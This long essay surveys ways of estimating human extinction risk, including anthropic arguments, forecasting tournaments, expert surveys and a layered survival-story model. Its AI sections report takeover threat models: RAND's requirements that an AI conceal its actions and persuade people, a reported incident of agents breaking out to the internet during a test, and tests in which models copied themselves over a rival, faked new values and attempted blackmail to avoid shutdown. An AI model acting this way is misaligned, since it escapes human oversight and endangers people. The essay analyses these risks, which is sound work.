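Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, try to avoid the bias by using the date when Earth formed. If some cosmic process often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would usually be destroyed before observers appeared. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

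Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check whether the bias affects their limits. They add to their model the time a species takes to produce observers, members who can collect and analyse evidence about its past. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits hardly change. Even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the limit of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

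When extinction tends to come quickly, the few species that produce observers also produce them quickly. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year and observers normally take a million years to appear. Species that produce observers before going extinct will typically do so after only about 1,000 years, so those observers will find a short past, unlike humans, who find a long one.

The limits fail if observers need a long and fixed time to develop. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that had it would find at least 200,000 years of survival in its past, whatever the risk. The paper argues that this is implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, fewer than one species in a hundred million would last that long, so the explanation works only if developing science unusually fast is even less likely. The timing of human development also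 seems to have varied widely. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

### Is the bias real?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both know Earth's whole history of eruptions. Jill could have found Earth lifeless, so the survival of life there is plainly evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth. They differ only in knowing which of the two they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate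 of the risk.

A longer record shows what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. Suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods of a million years, humanity survived it, Q is 0.1 as before, and P is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among histories in which humanity survives all eleven periods, a single eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But humanity has a 39 per cent chance of surviving all eleven periods if P is 1/11, and only a 0.14 per cent chance if P is 1/2, a ratio of about 280. Together, the two effects favour 1/11 by about 72 to one, exactly the same ratio as if eruptions were harmless.

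Thomas finds the same mistake in the 2019 test. Its adjusted calculation takes as given that humans became observers, then estimates what their long survival adds to the evidence. But humans had to survive to become observers, so the fact that they became observers is itself evidence of low risk. When Thomas includes all the evidence, the result is the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a number that does not depend on the extinction rate. The original limits therefore stand, even if observers need a fixed 200,000 years to develop.

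The centenarians are a misleading comparison because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, is a forum post about the paper. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected to the argument by describing a game in which players draw balls from a jar and lose if they draw a red one. Anyone still playing after many rounds will think red balls are rare, even if they are not, so the reader argued that survivors should distrust their experience. The reader withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that a shadow might remain if people compared themselves only with others at the same stage of a civilisation's history, but called this a strange choice and knew of nobody who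 had argued for it.

Thomas's case seems convincing. Even if it is wrong, the practical difference is small, because the limits barely change under most of the 2019 models. The remaining disagreement is about whether people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who will ever live, an assumption that leads to much more pessimistic arguments.

### Arguments from our place in time

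The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumes that we are not observing humanity at a special moment. There is then a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of its history. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the history has passed and 39/40 remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives

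200,000/39 ≈ 5,100 years < future < 39 × 200,000 = 7.8 million years.

More generally, the chance that something will last at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). This puts the risk of human extinction in the next century at only about 0.05 per cent. But it also makes an immense future unlikely, since humanity would have only about one chance in 5,000 of lasting the further billion years in the charity calculation that Pettigrew examined.

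Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports tests of the rule. One covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the original paper came out. By 2003, 312 of these cases were settled, and the rule's 95 per cent interval had been right in 295 of them (94.55 per cent).

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that Gott's rule works for a mixed group of things of all ages, but denies that it works for a single thing whose age we know. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) shows that once we know the age, the forecast depends on what we already knew about how long such things last. Applied to a single person, Gott's rule would give a one-month-old baby a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within a day, and a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120.

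Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applied to a random dog and not to the oldest in a group. All six dogs died before doubling their age.

Caves would use the rule only when nothing is known about the relevant time scales. Gott agrees that data on similar cases can give better forecasts, but replies that no such data exist for other intelligent species. There is some relevant evidence for humanity, however. Mammal species last about two million years on average, and Gott calculates from this that humanity has between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left. The frequency of asteroids and eruptions is also evidence, as is the invention of nuclear weapons, which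 has no effect on the result of Gott's rule. The rule's interval would be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew only humanity's age, but everyone knows more than that.

The philosopher John Leslie argues from the number of people rather than the length of time. In one of his examples, as adapted by Gott, one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random and draw number 7. That draw is a hundred times as likely from the urn with 10 balls, so you almost certainly chose that one. In the doomsday argument, which Leslie developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter, your place in the order of human births is like the number on the ball. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, your place is evidence for the smaller total, because it is a thousand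 times as likely under that total as under the larger one.

One reply is that you were more likely to exist if there were going to be more people, and this favours the larger total by the same factor. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects this reply and concludes that the risk of global catastrophe now exceeds 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent a century. Thomas gives a simpler reply, which is that if you know the chance of an event, that should normally be your degree of belief in it, however many people will live as a result. Otherwise, someone about to toss a fair coin would have to doubt that it was fair whenever the result affected the size of the future population.

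In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) examines a related argument for becoming more confident that humanity will not last beyond this era. Its premises are that the present looks like a turning point in history, and that it seems very unlikely in advance that we would be among the most important people who will ever live. Mogensen thinks this argument avoids the crucial flaw in Carter and Leslie's version, but that we still don't have to accept its conclusion.

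Successors complicate all of these arguments because the results depend on who is counted. If we count only humans, a small total is compatible with machines replacing them and lasting for billions of years. If we also count machine minds, the same reasoning predicts that they will not last long either. The arguments don't determine whom to count, which is another reason not to base a forecast on them.

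### Dangers without a long record

The limits on risk inferred from humanity's past survival apply only to dangers that have not grown. Modern life has made some natural hazards worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have killed only one isolated population, and a government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The survival record is still of some use for these hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

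Humanity's long past is almost no evidence that it is safe from entirely new dangers. Being scattered and adaptable helped people survive natural disasters, but according to *Extinction of the human species*, further breakthroughs are likely to allow weapons even more devastating than nuclear bombs.

The extinctions of other animals show that long survival is weak evidence of safety from a new threat. At the background rate used in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about 9 of the 29,400 vertebrate species in the study would die out between 1900 and 2050. About 543 have disappeared since 1900. Their long survival was good evidence that they could withstand droughts and volcanoes, but not that they could withstand humans with guns, ships and farms. Our ancestors probably drove some other hominin species to extinction as well.

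The method that sets a strict limit on natural risk sets only a very weak one on risk from technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they carried an extinction risk of about 2.8 per cent a year, humanity would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long. By the same standard that puts natural risk below 1 in 87,000 a year, the record therefore rules out only nuclear risks above 2.8 per cent a year. A risk at that level would give humanity about a 94 per cent chance of going extinct within a century. For a technology that has existed for only ten years, whether an engineered pathogen or an advanced AI system, the limit is about 21 per cent a year.

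## How likely is human extinction this century?

When a danger has no long record, researchers can work out what it would take to kill everyone, or ask well-informed people for a probability. The results are hard to reconcile, because most known hazards look unlikely to kill every human, yet many people who study them put the chance of extinction this century well above 1 per cent.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

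According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, a catastrophe would cause human extinction only if it killed almost everyone in all the environments where people live and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

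Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Today's population of 8.3 billion would fall below 5,000 only if no more than one person in 1.7 million survived.

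Familiar catastrophes fall far short of extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. One team of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, because smoke would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail. Another team predicts less soot and a milder effect. Even on the higher estimate, some 3 billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction, and reports that Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk from climate change very low. Other researchers think the worst climate outcomes have been studied too little. In one model, very high levels of carbon dioxide break up a type of cloud that cools the planet, which adds another 8°C of warming.

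For humanity to go extinct, the survivors of a disaster would also have to fail to recover. If power and food supplies broke down, cities would soon become uninhabitable, but people who already grow or catch their own food would suffer less. Humanity's low natural extinction rate in the past suggests that small groups with simple tools can survive for a very long time. However, a weakened civilisation might be unable to contain a second epidemic or deflect an asteroid, so disasters are more dangerous when they occur together. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks total extinction would be very hard to bring about, even with several of these threats combined.

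Living in scattered groups protects people less against something that spreads through the whole environment. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared that such bacteria could get past the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. Remoteness would also protect people less against an AI that was searching for survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that technologies nobody has developed yet may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, and researchers have no specific hazard to model for these.

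### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by Vermeer. The team tried to disprove its own starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

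The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate, and Vermeer summarized the results in Scientific American. Nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 in existence, since they could not produce as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs or contaminate all the world's farmland. Engineered disease could plausibly cause extinction, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but enough of the industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that they could not rule it out.

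By their account, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had gone.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The most doubtful requirement on the list is that the AI have extinction as an objective. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether humans survive. Humans have driven many other species to extinction without wanting them gone. Vermeer says that none of RAND's three scenarios could happen by accident, but even if that is true, it may not hold for every route to extinction.

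Critics also find the study's scope too narrow, because they see no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. They add that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might gain control after killing relatively few people and then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the rest. The physical obstacles RAND describes would matter much less in that case, although control would not by itself lead to extinction. RAND's later *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by Benjamin Boudreaux, describes how people might be disempowered without violence, by AI systems that replace them in decisions, join the groups that decide, or choose which options people see.

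The criticism has a weakness, because a threat that works by unspecified means is hard to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises this objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also trained as a microbiologist, says that biological work usually fails unless every step goes right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more intelligent system could trick people into doing the physical work.

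A 2026 incident provides some newer evidence about the abilities on RAND's list. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article. This suggests that concealment and coordination are less of an obstacle than they seemed in 2025, but it is not evidence that AI systems could run factories and power stations on their own.

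Sienicki and Sienicki break the argument for catastrophe into steps that do not depend on any particular weapon, and each step needs its own evidence. First, a hazardous process involving AI has effects in the real world. The effects then spread, attempts to stop them fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and whatever might have preserved or restored humanity also fails.

They do not estimate a probability, but a chain of events can be much less likely than any of its links. If a chain has six links and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent for each link, the chance is 1.6 per cent. But an AI that had already defeated the first attempts to stop it would probably be good at defeating later ones, so the last few probabilities might be close to 100 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki also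 distinguish several chains, which start from AI systems that pursue unintended goals, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition to deploy AI quickly. Blocking one leaves the others open.

### Forecasting tournaments

Early estimates of the total risk were high. In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophic risk gave a 19 per cent chance of human extinction before 2100. Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six is similar, but it also includes existential catastrophes that people survive. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, which is most of the total, and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He meant these numbers to be right only to an order of magnitude.

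The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they spent four months in four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

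The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave extinction a 6 per cent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 per cent for experts and 9 per cent for superforecasters. Both groups evidently thought that most such catastrophes would not cause extinction.

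The lower estimate of 1 per cent is a risk of about 1 in 7,800 a year if spread evenly over 78 years. Even that is higher than the weakest limit that humanity's survival record places on the risk of natural extinction, and slightly above the 0.01 per cent a year that Ng treats as a maximum. The experts' 6 per cent comes to about 0.08 per cent a year, close to the rate in the *Stern Review*.

The groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Individual estimates varied far more, with the middle 90 per cent ranging from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding seven people who answered zero.

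Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some who later commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format, in which replies to written comments could take more than a week. The choice of participants may matter too. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, which may have left those who took the subject most seriously.

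The form of the question can change the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this on them. If the effect were a thousandth as strong among experts, it would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand, whereas 1 and 6 per cent differ by a factor of six.

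The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. In May and June 2026, it asked them about AI killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, but not about extinction or disempowerment. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes this survey. The figures that do not assume a particular speed of progress come from insider.gr.

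| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters' main explanation for the difference was that fast progress would give governments and society less time to adapt.

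In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for the same kind of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 per cent among experts and 2.1 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median has hardly changed since then. The experts' median is now lower, but the two panels had different members, so this may not mean that anyone became less worried. In 2022, the experts' median for extinction from AI was about a quarter of their median for catastrophe. Applying that ratio to the 2026 figure of 5 per cent gives a little over 1 per cent for extinction. This conversion is rough, because a ratio between two medians need not match what any one forecaster believed.

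### What AI researchers think

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Since the question covers either outcome, we can't tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to extinction alone.

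Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven responded. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad.

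Estimates can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before the event started, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who worry about AI are more likely to join such groups, which partly explains the groups' high averages.

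Larger surveys of AI researchers since then have asked about other things. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a University College London poll of more than 4,200 researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 per cent thought the opposite. Someone could believe that the benefits are greater and still see a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Researchers seem to have been more anxious by late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Favouring that policy does not imply any particular probability of extinction. AI Impacts ran a newer round of its own survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025.

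*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The 10 per cent in the title again covers either extinction or disempowerment. These answers add little evidence about the risk, because language models learn from what people have written, including many of the estimates above.

### Individual estimates

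Individual estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and gave a numerical estimate.

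The table lists some recent estimates, taken from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Several are estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people count only extinction as "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

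| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade | Extinction | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction | International Business Times |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | "Doom", so possibly either | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly", so possibly either | Axios |
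| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", so possibly either | Axios |

Amodei's estimate often appears in lists of extinction estimates, though it covers more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier version, a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". MacAskill's estimate is also broader than extinction. In 2025 he called the existential risk from AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gave 1 to 40 per cent as an example. That estimate could include a takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless.

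Other forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it with human aims, and says that most people could then die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Only the second forecast is of literal extinction, and neither includes the probability that somebody will build such AI.

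Staff at AI companies deserve a hearing because they know about systems that the public has not seen. But this knowledge is better evidence of what the systems can do than of whether scattered groups of people could survive. Those who work on safety may also have chosen that work because they were already worried. Some readers suspected that Hubinger's warning was marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Hubinger described the figure as a personal view and, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, considered the risk from existing models low.

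Hinton has said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, agrees that any number is a guess, but thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Many people inside the companies may say 10 per cent just to mean that they are very unsure and cannot dismiss the possibility.

### How good are the forecasters?

The 2022 tournament also asked about AI progress, and some of those questions now have answers. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the outcomes that later happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. This measure covers only outcomes that happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would score well. Still, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more.

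That is some reason to distrust their low estimates. The 2026 panel thought AI would be much more dangerous if progress was rapid, so anyone who underestimates the speed of progress will probably underestimate the danger too. But a forecaster can be wrong about when AI will solve a hard mathematical problem and still be right about how difficult it would be to kill every human. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes will do little to show which side was right about extinction.

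Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts either. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving until then and the median expert gave it 94 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be able to check the forecasts. As a way around this problem, tournament participants also predicted one another's answers, and those who did so most accurately gave lower estimates of extinction. But skill at predicting other participants' answers is weak evidence of skill at predicting what AI systems will do.

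Treating extinction as negligible over the whole century therefore requires confidence that the true risk is far below 1 per cent. The physical obstacles to extinction justify a good deal of confidence about natural pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, but much less about AI or technologies that do not exist yet. For shorter plans, the timing of the risk matters. If it is spread evenly, the superforecasters' 1 per cent comes to about 0.26 per cent over twenty years and the experts' 6 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Hubinger expects a risk of more than 10 per cent in the first ten years alone, so anyone who leaves extinction out of even a twenty-year plan has to assume that he is wrong.

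## Should analysis start from survival or from destruction?

Surveys usually ask how likely extinction is and treat survival as the remaining probability. In arguments about AI, survival also tends to be the default. Those who are worried describe how AI could destroy humanity, as Sienicki and Sienicki do with their chain of steps, and sceptics look for a weak step. If they find one, they go back to assuming that humanity will survive.

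The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reverse this procedure in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the premises, and the authors ask on what grounds. They find four possible answers, which they call survival stories:

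- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have such a reason, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

"Destroy" is a loose term here, covering extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their own lives, which many researchers would call disempowerment. The figures also cover the next few thousand years. They are therefore not probabilities of human extinction and are not comparable with forecasts for 2100.

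### Four ways to survive

The main evidence against a technical plateau is that AI has kept improving as companies have spent more on computing power, and huge amounts of money and talent are going into further progress. The danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be enough. Sceptics reply that present methods cannot produce good planning, or that training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles might matter for decades, but that a plateau would have to last for millennia.

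A plateau might also fail to protect people from weaker AI. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which strike in one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which build up as a system becomes fragile. Before the financial crisis, banks ran down their cash reserves for years without obvious harm, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. AI of modest ability could similarly weaken many institutions at once. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI capable of destroying humanity over centuries would count as extremely powerful, so AI that reached that level would not have plateaued. But then a plateau has to stop AI at a much lower level, so anyone who accepts the reply should think a plateau less likely.

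A cultural plateau is hard to achieve because AI development is a race. Each developer gains from continuing while everyone shares the risk, and a country that stops cannot make its rivals stop. An accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban, but very large accidents are unlikely, and smaller ones probably wouldn't be enough. Cars, for example, are still legal even though crashes kill more than a million people a year.

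There may also be no warning, because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents*, a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it. They suggest that campaigners for a ban should use public anger about job losses instead. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such anger has usually only delayed automation. The one lasting exception they found is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A global ban would be harder, since discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy.

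In this argument, alignment does not require AI systems to be good, only to have no reason to destroy humanity. Trouble is still likely, because companies want AI workers that serve their interests against other people's, most goals require scarce resources, and an AI may resist human control. If a system were indifferent to humans and left Earth, companies would go back to building ones they could use. On this view, the standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust it towards the answers those people prefer, also probably won't work for much more powerful systems.

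Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflict does not have to end in destruction. States favour their own citizens and often clash, but that alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Wanting some power is also different from wanting it whatever the consequences. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more is not always better for him. Svarc argues that the case for expecting destruction requires much stronger support, namely evidence that for a wide range of goals an AI's best option is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. The evidence of failed alignment also seemed thin. In one cited example, a model had learned to ask an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

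In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues point out that states restrain one another partly through the threat of retaliation, and humans may be unable to threaten a far more powerful AI. They also cite newer tests in which advanced models planned to overwrite a competing model with copies of themselves, pretended to have accepted new values, and attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These tests are good evidence that alignment can fail, but they don't show that conflict would lead to destruction, which is the step Svarc found missing. Still, Cappelen and colleagues need only a moderate chance that alignment fails, and Svarc's objections don't make that chance negligible.

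Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, but human supervisors make mistakes and off switches can break. If the risk stayed at Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. But better AI might improve oversight, and if the risk halved every century, that chance would be about 82 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind repeatedly, because new abilities will appear before anyone knows how to control them and developers with safe systems will keep building more powerful ones. As in the debate about the time of perils, the disagreement depends on whether the danger keeps coming back.

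### Multiplying the chances of failure

The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Destruction requires every layer to fail. If T, C, A and O stand for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, then

P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A).

Each term is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives the paper's examples, with the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

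| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each failure nine times as likely as the strong optimist does, and after four multiplications their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Someone who gives each layer between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of success gets a probability of destruction between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper prints 24 per cent for the lower figure, which is what five layers would give.)

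Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, a lower figure requires giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75 per cent chance. They consider that a strong claim, but a reader who agrees with Svarc might accept it. In their reply they add that their estimates fit surveys of AI researchers, but this is weak support for a method that can produce almost any number.

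### Layers that fail together

The formula is correct even if the layers are not independent, because each term already allows for the earlier failures. People make mistakes when they estimate each layer's chance of failure separately and then multiply. Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. Each layer on its own then has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives 6.25 per cent. The right answer is the average of the optimist's 0.01 per cent and the pessimist's 65.6 per cent, or about 33 per cent. If the first layer fails, the pessimist is probably right, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If all four layers always failed together, the risk would be 50 per cent and three of them would add no protection.

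The same problem affects plans that combine several safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance that every protection fails is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. Protections that share a weakness would be far less reliable.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, identifies one likely shared weakness. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which will not work if alignment has failed. If half of the ways oversight might succeed depend on aligned AI, its chance of success after alignment fails drops from 50 to 25 per cent, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Grossi also considers oversight that depends on a ban. If a third of the ways depend on aligned AI, a third on a ban and a third on neither, the risk is 10.4 per cent. The exact figures depend on treating the categories as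 equally likely, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial.

Efforts to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. If a ban eventually failed, researchers might have only outdated methods for controlling the AI that somebody then built. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case in which a safety success prevents a ban. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity.

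### Missing stories

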